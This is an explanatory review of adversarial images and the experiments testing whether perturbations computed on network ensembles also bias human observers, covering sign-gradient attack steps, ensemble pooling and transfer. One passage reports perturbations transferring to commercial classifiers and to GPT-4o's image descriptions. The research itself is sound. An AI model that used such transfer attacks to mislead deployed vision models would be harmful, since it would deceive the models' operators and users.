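# Adversarial images that transfer from neural networks to human observers

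## Adversarial images and how human vision is tested

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly, by calculation, so that a neural network assigns it to the wrong class. In the best-known example, a network classifies an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, though people still see a panda. Researchers first described such images in 2013, and for some years most of them assumed the alterations had no effect on people. Since 2018, several groups have tested this by showing altered images to people and measuring whether their answers shift toward the class that the networks assign. The answers do shift, usually by a little, but by a great deal in one line of work.

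### From pixels to class probabilities

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 150,528 values, each an intensity level from 0 to 255. The network multiplies these values by learned weights, sums the products, passes the results through more layers that work similarly, and produces a score z_c for each class c. Networks trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this work, have 1,000 classes. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e^(z_c) by the sum of e^(z_k) over all classes k. The network's answer is the most probable class. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that making a single pixel a little redder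 shifts all the probabilities a little.

An adversarial perturbation is a combination of many small changes to an image's pixel values, found by optimisation. It can be untargeted, lowering the probability of the correct class without specifying what replaces it, or targeted, raising the probability of one chosen class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label. They took randomly chosen photographs that the network AlexNet had classified correctly and got it to label them all "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two intensity levels.

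Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why tiny changes to an image can greatly change a network's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every value changes by a small amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the score rises by ε·m·n. Each change is tiny, but all 150,528 of them raise the score, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply. Their panda image needed a change of only about one intensity level per value to be misclassified.

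### What the harmlessness seemed to prove

Szegedy and colleagues had expected a good classifier to ignore perturbations this small, because they cannot change what kind of object a picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues judged the failure more harshly. They wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts that make a label correct, and had built a Potemkin village that fails outside ordinary data. The same reasoning matters in vision science, where some researchers use these networks as models of the primate visual system. If changes to an image flip a network's category labels but not people's, the network is at best an incomplete model of human vision. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) set out this argument in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* before challenging its factual basis.

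Researchers still debate how adversarial images relate to human perception. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) treat these images as a mismatch between machine and human perception. They judge that networks are still far less robust than people after a decade of work.

The evidence about people is weaker. Researchers measured how networks responded to the altered images, but mostly judged how people responded by looking at the images themselves. Someone who calls the altered panda a panda shows that the evidence for "panda" was strongest, but the perturbation may still have influenced them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) could find no thorough experiment on this question when they took it up in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

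### Transfer, and networks trained to resist

There was some reason to suspect that adversarial perturbations might influence people. A perturbation computed on one network often causes errors in another, an effect that researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found it between networks with different numbers of layers, and even between networks trained on separate sets of images. Among their small classifiers of handwritten digits, perturbations made for one network caused errors on between 2% and 87% of images in another, depending on the pair. Attacking several networks at once, known as an ensemble, makes transfer more likely because the perturbation can depend less on the quirks of any one of them. Experiments on people have to rely on transfer, because nobody can read out the brain's weights and optimise against them. They therefore test whether a perturbation computed entirely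 on artificial networks also affects human vision, which works very differently.

Which networks one starts from turns out to matter. A standard network has had no defence against perturbations built into its training. A robust network has gone through adversarial training, in which the trainer keeps generating adversarial images against the current network and teaches it to label them correctly. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, give the usual formulation, which goes back to Madry and colleagues. One looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the expected value of

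max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), taken over all perturbations δ within the budget,

where x is an image, y its correct label and L the training loss. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the learning. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate of a digit classifier on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped.

Networks described as "robust" resist attack better than standard ones, but they still make many errors. Salvatore and colleagues describe a standard network for small photographs that classifies 94.8% of unaltered images correctly, but none when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong robust ImageNet networks. The best of them classifies 79.7% of unaltered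 images correctly, and 62.3% when an attacker may change each value by up to 4 levels. The scores under attack are upper bounds, since a better attack might succeed where the known ones fail.

### Putting perturbations on one scale

Every experiment sets a pixel budget, written ε, which is the largest perturbation it allows. The trouble for a reader is that different groups measure it with different norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change made to any single pixel value, given here in levels out of 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, given here with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour image moves by k levels, then

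ℓ2 = (k / 255) × √150,528 ≈ 388 × k / 255.

| Change to every value | ℓ2 norm | Where this size occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 3.0 | smallest budget of Veerabadran and colleagues |
| 4 levels | 6.1 | training budget of the robust networks in Reznik and colleagues |
| 16 levels | 24.3 | largest budget of Veerabadran and colleagues with unlimited viewing |
| about 20 levels | 30 | budget for the main results of Gaziv and colleagues |
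| 32 levels | 48.7 | main budget of Elsayed and colleagues |
| 255 levels | 388 | all black to all white |

Gaziv and colleagues estimate that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in ℓ2 distance, and people still recognise objects reliably under random perturbations of up to 30.

The conversion assumes that the change is spread evenly, which it need not be. An ℓ∞ budget of 16 levels limits the change in each pixel value to 16 levels, whereas an ℓ2 budget of 30 would let an attacker turn 300 black pixels white and leave the rest of the picture untouched. The conversion also depends on image size. On the 256 by 256 images that Veerabadran and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the same limit of 16 levels per value comes to an ℓ2 of about 28.

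Changes with equal norms can also differ in visibility. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen, Zhu and colleagues had people strengthen a change step by step until they could just notice it, and analysed the answers of the 42 who passed attention checks. On a photograph of a macaw, participants noticed adversarial noise at a median ℓ2 norm equivalent to about 2 levels per value, but noticed an even shift of every value toward mid-grey only at about 8.5 levels. Visibility also depended on where the change was. With 288 red values altered in a photograph of a cat, people needed a median change of 62 levels to notice it when the values were scattered at random, and 37 when they lay around the eyes. No pixel norm of any order fitted the data. Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 used such norms, half of those because earlier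 papers had.

The norm of a change to an image doesn't reliably measure how visible the change is to people. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that a change stands out more on a clear sky than on gravel, where strong local contrast masks it. Rotating a picture very slightly is almost invisible but changes a great many pixel values, while erasing a few important edges can alter what people see even though the norm of the change is small. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) uses both of these cases to argue against the norms.

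Some attack methods alter images more noticeably than others, even at the same budget. In a small study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people looked at images from four attack methods, all limited to 16 levels, and picked the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of one method's images and only about 30% of those from each of two others.

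Published results still give a rough sense of how visible each size of perturbation is. Redgrave and Czajka found that people almost always miss the smallest ones. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that a learned measure of image difference rates a change of 8 levels as slightly smaller than cropping two pixels and resizing, and that close inspection reveals the change in a minority of images. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated pictures, measures structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images. It falls to 0.85 at 8 levels, 0.63 at 16 and 0.47 at 32. These scores are computed, and Sen and colleagues found that structural similarity does not match what people notice either, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. There is little doubt that people can see a change of 32 levels, since Elsayed and colleagues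 chose that size knowing that people would notice it on the screen.

### Catching a weak influence

If people are asked an open question about what an altered picture of a dog shows, nearly everyone will say "a dog", or perhaps "a grainy dog". Those answers wouldn't reveal a slight bias toward "cat". Experimenters therefore use forced choice, in which participants must pick one of the answers or images offered. Guessing then gives a known score, the chance level, which is 50% with two options and about 11% with nine. Perceptual bias is how far above chance people choose the option that the perturbation favours. To compare effects across studies, researchers often report Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation.

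A forced choice cannot show whether a perturbation influences people if the object in the photograph determines their answer. Veerabadran and colleagues call the object the predominant signal and the perturbation the subordinate signal. The subordinate signal can determine a network's decision, but the predominant signal normally determines a person's.

A perturbation can influence an observer without measurably changing their answers, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose an observer weighs the evidence for "dog" against "cat" with some random error, and the perturbation in every case shifts the balance toward "cat" by a fifth of the error's standard deviation. If the photograph favours "dog" by four standard deviations, the observer answers "dog" on more than 99.99% of trials with or without the perturbation, and no feasible experiment would detect the difference. If the photograph favours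 "dog" by only one standard deviation, the perturbation lowers "dog" answers from 84% to 79%. If it favours neither, the perturbation raises "cat" answers from 50% to 58%.

Showing a photograph briefly can weaken its influence on people's answers, leaving more room for the perturbation to affect them. Elsayed and colleagues presented each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed immediately by a backward mask of ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. The mask cuts short the visual processing that can otherwise continue after an image disappears, so people begin to make mistakes even on unaltered pictures. Elsayed and colleagues also kept the exposure short to limit the time for signals to travel back from later to earlier stages of visual processing, which should make human vision more like the one-way pass through their networks. This explanation of masking is plausible,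 but their experiment did not test it separately.

An experimenter can also leave the true class off the list of choices, for instance by showing an airplane and offering only "cat" and "dog". In another design, the participant sees two altered versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and says which looks more like a cat. Both versions show the same object, so the participant cannot choose between them based on what the object is.

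Each of these designs can pick up effects other than the one it is meant to measure. Any speckle over a briefly seen dog may make the dog harder to recognise, even if the speckle has nothing to do with cats. The usual check is a flipped control, in which the experimenter mirrors the perturbation before adding it to the image. Mirroring keeps the perturbation's strength and overall statistics but breaks its fit to the picture underneath. No control changes the fact that a forced choice records only a preference among the options. Someone who answers "cat" to an altered airplane may not have seen anything resembling a cat, and might well have said "airplane" if that had been an option.

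### What counts as a human error

Testing whether adversarial images can fool people is pointless if they are defined, as writers often describe them, as images that a machine gets wrong and a person gets right. If "wrong" means differing from what people say, then people can never be wrong. Requiring the perturbation to be imperceptible creates the same problem, because a change that alters what someone perceives is not imperceptible.

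Elsayed and colleagues rejected both requirements. They define an adversarial image as one designed to cause a mistake, and a mistake has to be judged against a standard other than the observer's answer at that moment. The standard is obvious for some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, where the right answer does not depend on what hurried people guess. It is less obvious for pictures, because an altered photograph is strictly no longer a photograph of any real scene. They therefore treated the label that people had given the unaltered image as the truth, and counted any other answer to the altered version as an error, whether it came from a network or a person. By this standard, a participant who glimpses an altered picture of a spider and reports a snake has made a mistake in the same sense as the network.

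The solution depends on the assumption that the perturbation is too small to change what the picture really shows. Elsayed and colleagues supported it by noting that people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. Hurried observers can therefore be checked against unhurried ones, but this check fails when unhurried observers change their answers too. The perturbation may have fooled them, or it may have turned the picture into a picture of something else, and Elsayed and colleagues conceded that settling this would need a better standard than human labelling. The problem is most serious for Gaziv and colleagues, who also score answers against the original label but use perturbations strong enough to change what most people report without any mask. It does not affect the side-by-side comparisons, in which observers are asked, for example, which of two altered omelettes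 looks more like a cat. Neither answer is an error, so these comparisons measure only bias.

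## How a perturbation is computed from several networks at once

Elsayed and colleagues in 2018 and Veerabadran and colleagues in 2023 computed the perturbations for Google's experiments on people in nearly the same way. They used an ensemble of networks to score a photograph for the target class, changed every pixel value slightly in the direction that raised the score, and repeated these steps. Each group also added a step meant to suit human vision.

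### Scoring a picture for "cat"

A network's logits are its raw class scores before the softmax. Veerabadran and colleagues averaged the logits of six networks to get one score S_i for each class i.

Many ImageNet classes are too specific for ordinary participants, who may not know a Chesapeake Bay retriever when they see one. Both groups therefore pooled fine classes into familiar ones such as "dog" and "cat". The pooled score for a familiar class c is

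S_c = log Σ(i in c) exp S_i − log Σ(j not in c) exp S_j.

S_c is the log odds that the picture belongs to class c, so the probability that it does is P_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−S_c)).

For example, a network with five classes might give a picture logits of 2 and 1 for two kinds of cat and 4, 3 and 0 for three other things. The exponentials sum to about 10.1 for the cats and 75.7 for the rest. S_cat is then log 10.1 − log 75.7, or about −2.0, and the cat probability is about 0.12.

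S_cat depends most on the highest logit among the cat classes and the highest among their rivals. Raising the higher cat logit from 2 to 2.1 adds about 0.07 to S_cat, and so does lowering the top rival from 4 to 3.9, but raising the lower cat logit by 0.1 adds only 0.03. A perturbation toward "cat" therefore tends to favour whichever cat class the networks already assign the highest probability.

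Pooling favors categories that contain more ImageNet classes. ImageNet has 120 classes of dog and 7 of bottle, so a network that gave all 1,000 classes equal logits would assign "dog" a probability of 12% and "bottle" 0.7%. When Veerabadran and colleagues set two target categories against each other, they corrected for this by randomly selecting, for each image, only as many classes from the larger category as the smaller one contained.

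Elsayed and colleagues worked in the other order, pooling within each of their ten networks and then averaging the pooled scores. Averaging log-odds gives heavy weight to a network whose output differs sharply from the others'. If one network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.001, the mean probability is 0.45, but the mean log-odds corresponds to a probability of only 0.09. An image that fools only the first network therefore scores poorly. Averaging also gives more influence to networks with larger logits. Veerabadran and colleagues calibrated their networks beforehand by rescaling the logits so that each network's confidence better matched how often it was right.

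### Changing the pixels

The calculation converts the score into a loss, which it then tries to minimize. For a targeted perturbation, the loss is J = −log P_c, which shrinks as the target class becomes more probable. Veerabadran and colleagues also needed images that looked less like a class, and for those they used −log(1 − P_c).

Working backward through the networks gives the gradient of J, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The recipe keeps only the sign of each entry:

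new value = old value − α × sign(∂J/∂value).

Elsayed and colleagues set the step size α to 2 intensity levels. Each step ignores the size of the gradient, because an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel value change by the same maximum amount, and even values with little influence may as well change that much. After each step, the method clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. It then computes a new gradient and steps again.

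To continue the example, suppose the picture has four pixel values, and that raising each by one level would change S_cat by +0.03, −0.05, +0.01 and −0.02. The step adds 2 levels to the first and third values and subtracts 2 from the second and fourth. S_cat rises by 2 × (0.03 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.02) = 0.22, to about −1.8, and the cat probability goes from 0.12 to 0.14. A budget of 32 levels allows sixteen such steps. If the slopes stayed the same, S_cat would end at about 1.5 and the cat probability at 0.82. In a real network the slopes change as the picture does, so the recipe recomputes the gradient at every step.

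Before adding perturbations, Elsayed and colleagues compressed the photographs' pixel values into the range from 40 to 215, so that the perturbation would not push them below black or above white. They scaled up any perturbation that was below the size limit. They then kept only the images that fooled all ten networks, or at least seven of the ten when the true class would not be among the participants' options.

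### Why one network is not enough

Repeated steps against a single network fit the perturbation too closely to that network. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured this in a benchmark of more than a hundred attack methods, all with a budget of 16 levels. A single large sign step computed on ResNet-50 fooled that network on 49.2% of images and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, on 11.9%. Ten small steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but the transformer on only 7.5%.

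*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced computing a perturbation on several networks at once so that its target label would transfer better to other networks. The experiments used five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs, each assigned a target label far in meaning from its true one. Perturbations computed on one network made another give the target label on only 0% to 4% of images. Perturbations computed on four networks together made the fifth give the target label on 11% to 46% of images, depending on which network was held out. The four-network perturbations distorted the images somewhat more, but enlarging the single-network perturbations had not improved their transfer.

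They also found that the gradients of different networks are nearly at right angles to one another, which at first sight makes any transfer surprising. A simple model shows how it can still happen. Suppose each network's gradient has a part common to all networks and a part of its own, the private parts are unrelated, and the cosine of the angle between any two networks' gradients is ρ. Averaging K networks keeps the common part and shrinks the private parts, so the cosine between the average and the gradient of a new network is

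ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

With ρ = 0.02, using one network gives a cosine of 0.02 with the new network, and using ten gives about 0.06. The cosine never exceeds 0.14, however many networks are used. Even 0.06 is substantial in a space of 150,528 pixel values, where a random direction typically gives about 0.003.

The model implies diminishing returns, and experiments on much larger ensembles support this. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024; a different Liu and Chen from those cited earlier) reports attacks on up to 64 classifiers at once with a budget of 8 levels. The success rate of targeted attacks on unseen networks grew with the logarithm of the ensemble's size, so going from 32 networks to 64 gains about as much as going from one to two. Plain averaging worked badly in very large ensembles because the gradients increasingly cancelled, and the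 researchers used a method that looks for directions common to the networks' gradients.

For small ensembles, it is less clear that anything beats a plain average. Wang and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that equal weighting is suboptimal. Attacking four convolutional networks with equal weights succeeded on 66.8% of images, averaged over all the networks and defences in the benchmark. Of the four more elaborate weighting or gradient schemes they recommend, three did worse and the fourth reached 67.1%. The most successful method, at 74.1%, instead drew many variants of a network from a probability distribution over its parameters.

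The variety of networks in an ensemble should matter as well as their number. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived this mathematically in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* and tested it with 54 networks. They advise using more networks, more diverse ones and, where the perturbation overfits, less complex ones. By that standard the 2018 ensemble was rather narrow, since all ten networks were convolutional, came from the Inception and ResNet families, and were trained on ImageNet.

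All of this concerns transfer between machines. The evidence that ensemble size matters for people is a set of pictures in the appendix to Elsayed and colleagues' paper. They altered one photograph of a cat toward "dog" using between one and ten networks, and the result looks markedly less like a dog when fewer networks are used. This is only a reasonable hint, because they picked a cat that already resembled a dog to make subtle effects easy to see, and they did not use the photograph in their experiment. Liu and colleagues, in the 2024 work, also judged by eye that their perturbations looked more like the target as the ensemble grew.

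### Blurring and moving the picture

The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, whereas a network receives the whole picture equally sharp. A perturbation that relied on fine detail near the edge of the picture might fool networks but be invisible to someone looking at the middle. Elsayed and colleagues therefore put a retinal layer in front of each network to blur the picture increasingly towards its edges.

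The researchers could calculate how much to blur each part of the picture because they controlled the viewing conditions. Participants sat 61 centimetres from a picture 15.24 centimetres wide and looked at its centre, so its edges were about 7 degrees from the centre of gaze and its corners about 10. The researchers used measurements of the macaque visual system to estimate the finest detail visible at each angle. The blurring layer then built each pixel from copies of the picture blurred to different degrees. Because the blur is differentiable, the gradient can pass back through it, which smooths the gradient. Neighbouring gradient values near the edge then tend to have the same sign, which makes the perturbation coarser there.

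Elsayed and colleagues also trained five of their ten networks with the layer in place. Four of these had counterparts with the same architecture but without the layer, and the counterparts were 3.5 to 5 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet.

It is doubtful whether the blurring helps. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that it was important, and showed that the same dog-like cat looked less like a dog when they computed the perturbation without it. Veerabadran and colleagues kept the blurring layer in 2023 but called it inessential, because they found that it did not reliably produce a strong increase in the perturbation's effect on people. The later result deserves more weight because it rests on participants' choices rather than one picture. It may not apply to brief glimpses, though, because people with unlimited time can look straight at the edges of a picture, and the assumption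 behind the layer about where they are looking is then wrong.

Most of Veerabadran and colleagues' participants took part online, on screens of various sizes and at unknown distances and angles. The researchers modeled these differences as geometric changes to the picture. At each step of the calculation, they rotated it by a random angle of up to 30 degrees, scaled it to between half and all of its width, and shifted it by up to a quarter of its width in either direction, then computed the gradient for the transformed picture. Over many steps, this raises the average of log P_c across viewing conditions, so a pattern that works only at one exact position and size contributes little.

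Similar transformations also help perturbations transfer between networks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, randomly resizing and padding the picture before computing each gradient raised the success rate of untargeted perturbations from ResNet-50 against the vision transformer from 14.5% to 27.5%. Their best method, which combines several transformations with random noise, reached 90.6% using ResNet-50 alone, compared with 32.2% for a plain average of four networks without transformations. Varying the picture can evidently help more than adding networks. However, these figures measure only transfer between networks, so they don't show how much the random transformations added to the effect on people.

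### Success on networks left out of the ensemble

Before showing their images to people, Elsayed and colleagues tested them on a standard ResNet and an Inception network trained partly on adversarial images, neither of which had been used to compute the perturbations. The perturbations worked best for cats and dogs, producing the target class on 87% and 89% of images on the two networks, and worst for broccoli and cabbage, at 57% and 74%.

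When the perturbation was turned upside down as a control, the two networks assigned at most 1.5% of images to the target class and still classified between 85% and 95% correctly. They classified only 6% to 17% of the adversarial images correctly. The networks were therefore responding to how the perturbation lined up with the picture, and any difference in people's answers between the two conditions would need a similar explanation.

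The success rates probably overstate how well the method works. The images were selected because they fooled the whole ensemble, and both held-out networks were closely related to networks in it. Transfer to less similar networks is usually weaker. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, four methods designed for targeted attacks and run on ResNet-50 alone made the vision transformer give the chosen label on 1% to 23% of images. Liu and colleagues also submitted the 2016 ensemble images to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own set of labels, whose networks and training data were unknown. They judged 18% of its answers to be close to the target, compared with 2% for images computed on a single network.

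Perturbations computed from larger or better-chosen ensembles transfer better to other models. In 2024, Liu and colleagues computed perturbations from twelve networks trained on image-caption pairs, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe the resulting images. With a budget of 16 levels, the share of images whose descriptions mentioned the target ranged from 52% for cars to 99% for cats.

Even tiny perturbations can transfer well to another network if the test is a comparison. In one of the 2023 experiments, a network outside the ensemble chose between two versions of a photograph, each altered toward a different class. With changes of only 2 levels, its choice matched the perturbation 85.3% of the time, compared with 52% for people and 50% for random guessing.

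## The 2018 experiment with brief, masked images

Elsayed and colleagues tested their perturbations on 38 people, who saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and then chose between two labels. People made more mistakes on adversarial images than on the same photographs with the perturbation turned upside down. When neither label was right, they tended to pick the one that the perturbation favoured. These effects were far smaller than those on networks, and several of the researchers later conceded that some of the extra mistakes may have a more ordinary explanation.

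### How a session ran

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues describe the timing of a trial in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*, the slides for a September 2018 talk. Participants looked at a central cross for between half a second and a second. A picture then appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by masks lasting 200 milliseconds in all. Participants had until 2.2 or 2.5 seconds after the masks to press one of two buttons, which gave them time to answer without rushing. Only their first press counted.

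Each session dealt with a single pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each of the two buttons stood for the same class throughout the session. Not everyone did all three pairs. Veerabadran and colleagues, who republished part of the data in 2023, list 35 people for cats and dogs, 32 for broccoli and cabbage, and 24 for spiders and snakes. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

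The researchers tried to stop people from answering correctly without recognising anything. For example, they removed photographs with large green lawns from the cat and dog sessions because these nearly always showed dogs. They also randomised which button stood for which class, and gave participants practice trials with long exposures and feedback.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues asked whether people might have pressed the wrong button by mistake. Some surely did, but each session mixed clean, adversarial and flipped images in equal numbers, so these mistakes should have been about equally common for all three. They lower accuracy for every kind of image and cannot explain a difference between them.

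### Clean, adversarial, flipped and false

All ten networks in the ensemble classified the clean photographs correctly, but people sometimes made mistakes because they saw the photographs only briefly. These mistakes provided a baseline to estimate how many errors on the altered pictures came from the short exposure alone.

In the adversarial condition, the perturbation pushed the networks toward the session's other class, such as from cat to dog or from dog to cat. It could change each pixel value by at most 32 levels. If people made more mistakes on these images than on clean ones, the perturbation was affecting them, though any strong speckle might do the same. The flipped control, which used the same perturbations turned upside down, was meant to rule that out.

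Comparing adversarial with flipped images cannot show whether the perturbation pushed people toward "cat" or only away from "dog", because participants had only two buttons and would press "cat" in either case. Someone who cannot make out the dog and guesses will answer "cat" half the time. Veerabadran and colleagues raised this concern in 2023 when they republished the comparison.

The fourth condition, which Elsayed and colleagues called "false", separates the two possibilities by omitting the correct answer. For example, an image of an airplane was perturbed toward "cat" or "dog", and participants could choose only between those two. The maximum perturbation was slightly larger, at 40 levels. Every answer was wrong, so the researchers could measure only how often people chose the class that the perturbation targeted.

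In the recorded talk *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) explained why the chance level in this experiment is 50% even for people who favour one answer. Equal numbers of pictures carried perturbations toward each class. Someone who answers "cat" on 70% of trials regardless of the picture would match the target on 70% of the pictures altered toward "cat" and 30% of those altered toward "dog", which averages to 50%.

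Making an airplane harder to see also gives observers no reason to choose the targeted class. For them to choose it more than 50% of the time, the perturbation must contain something that favours that class over the other for a human observer. The false condition is therefore the experiment's strongest evidence for a directed effect.

The condition had no flipped version, so it cannot show whether a perturbation toward "dog" has to fit the picture or would look slightly dog-like on top of anything. The cue could also be fairly shallow, such as a tint or texture that people associate with one of the two classes. The researchers screened their photographs for giveaway colours, but that does not rule out a giveaway in the perturbations. The effect would still be directed in either case.

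### More mistakes, and mistakes in the chosen direction

In the false condition, people chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. The effect was largest for spiders and snakes, smaller for cats and dogs, and smallest for broccoli and cabbage, and the differences between pairs were significant (p < 0.05). Elsayed and colleagues plotted these rates in the paper and slides but did not give the numbers. In the later talk, Elsayed described the effects as very small compared with those on neural networks.

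When the right answer was available, most participants were less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, and average accuracy was significantly lower. Most were also less accurate on adversarial images than on flipped ones. Over all trials, that difference was significant for cats and dogs and for the vegetables (p < 0.001 for each), but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

Spiders and snakes gave the strongest steering in the false condition but the weakest result here, which is a little odd. The most likely reason is that this pair had the fewest participants, since a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. It is hard to say more without printed accuracies. Veerabadran and colleagues reanalysed the extra errors on adversarial images and found that, averaged over the pairs, they were reliable, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9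 percentage points.

Some pictures had a much larger effect than average. Two of the seven people who glimpsed one clean photograph of a dog called it a cat. All seven who saw the adversarial version called it a cat, but only one of the six who saw the flipped version did. One of the four people who saw a clean photograph of a spider reported a snake, as did four of the six who saw the adversarial version. Elsayed and colleagues picked these examples from hundreds of photographs, each seen by only a few people, so a few would look this striking by luck.

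Another reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper suggested that the effect might arise simply because cats and dogs look alike in a brief glimpse. This resemblance surely raises the number of mistakes, but it cannot explain why adversarial images produced more mistakes than images with the perturbation flipped upside down, since a cat resembles a dog just as much in both. The resemblance does limit how far the error result generalises. All three pairs consist of things that people might plausibly confuse, so the experiment doesn't show that a perturbation could make anyone mistake a dog for a cabbage when "dog" is one of the answers.

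### How quickly people answered

In the false condition, people answered fastest on spiders and snakes, where the perturbations biased their choices most, and slowest on vegetables, where the bias was smallest. Elsayed and colleagues reported a correlation of −1 between response time and bias (p < 0.01) and suggested that people might be more confident when the perturbation works better.

This correlation is based on three points, one for each pair of classes. Three items ranked by two unrelated quantities will come out in exactly opposite orders one time in six. The correlation coefficient adds little evidence, because for three points drawn from unrelated normal distributions it lies above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time. A p-value below 0.01 does mean that the three averages fell almost exactly on a straight line, but there was no particular reason to expect a straight line. The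 averages also weren't independent, since many people took part in more than one kind of session. And people may respond faster to snakes than to cabbages regardless of the perturbation.

Comparing answers within each pair avoids that last problem. Elsayed and colleagues sorted the answers for each pair into three groups by speed and concluded that quicker answers followed the perturbation more often. This fits the idea of confidence better than the correlation does. However, four of the p-values on their plot of these results range from 0.05 to 0.31, so the trend is not firmly established for every pair and every step in speed.

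When the right answer was available, people instead took longer on average over adversarial images than over clean or flipped ones, although only two of the comparisons were significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that the perturbation was competing with the content of the photograph. A perturbation toward "dog" makes it easier to choose between "cat" and "dog" when the photograph shows an airplane, because nothing else favours either answer, but harder when it shows a cat, because the perturbation conflicts with the evidence for "cat". This explanation is sensible, but the researchers devised it after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

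### Perturbations that may hide the evidence

The flipped control has a weakness that Veerabadran and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Suppose the easiest way to make the networks classify a photograph of a dog as a cat is to break up the outline of the muzzle. The adversarial perturbation will then lie across the muzzle, but the flipped perturbation may fall on the carpet and leave the muzzle clear. People would make more mistakes on the adversarial version than on the flipped one, even though nothing in it looked like a cat to them.

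The large perturbation makes this worry more serious, because a larger change can cover up more of the picture. Elsayed noted that changes of less than 8 levels are usually enough to fool a network, and that the team used 32 because the exposure was so short.

Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with no time limit on 50 people recruited online. They misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the flipped ones, a significant difference (d = 0.45). The researchers conceded that hidden parts of the image might account for some of the 2018 effect.

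The difference was 4.6 percentage points without a time limit and probably between 4 and 9 in the brief experiment, but subtracting one from the other would not show how much of the effect came from hiding features. The interval for the brief experiment covers all three pairs of classes, while the later check covered only cats and dogs, with different people on different screens. A missing muzzle may also matter more in a glimpse than when a viewer has time to look for the ears or tail. On the other hand, some of the untimed errors may come from a pull toward the wrong class, because the side-by-side comparisons of 2023 found such a pull in people with unlimited time.

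The check therefore shows that hiding parts of the object could matter, but not how much. Hiding could explain little of the result in the false condition, because covering parts of an airplane might make it harder to recognise but would rarely make it look more like a dog than a cat.

### What unlimited time changes

Elsayed and colleagues released the first version of their paper in early 2018 as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*. They later replaced "Human" with "Time-Limited Humans", which matched the original abstract. The new title is more accurate because they had shown the effect only for brief exposures. They wrote in their slides that it "mostly vanishes" when people look for longer.

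There was little evidence for that statement in 2018. The main example was the adversarial image of a spider that four of six people had mistaken for a snake when they saw it briefly. Elsayed and colleagues sent the image to 13 people in a survey after the experiment, and none called it a snake. The untimed check in 2023 is better evidence. People classified 86.5% of the adversarial cat and dog images correctly, which supports the word "mostly", but they still made some extra errors.

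Elsayed and colleagues thought people probably did better with more time because of feedback, the signals from later to earlier stages of vision that the short exposures were meant to limit. These signals may correct a mistaken first impression. If so, adding feedback connections to neural networks might make them more robust too. Veerabadran and colleagues cite later studies in which such connections made networks harder to fool.

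Alternatively, they suggested, people with unlimited time might still be vulnerable to different adversarial images, which networks without feedback fail to produce because these networks differ too much from human vision.

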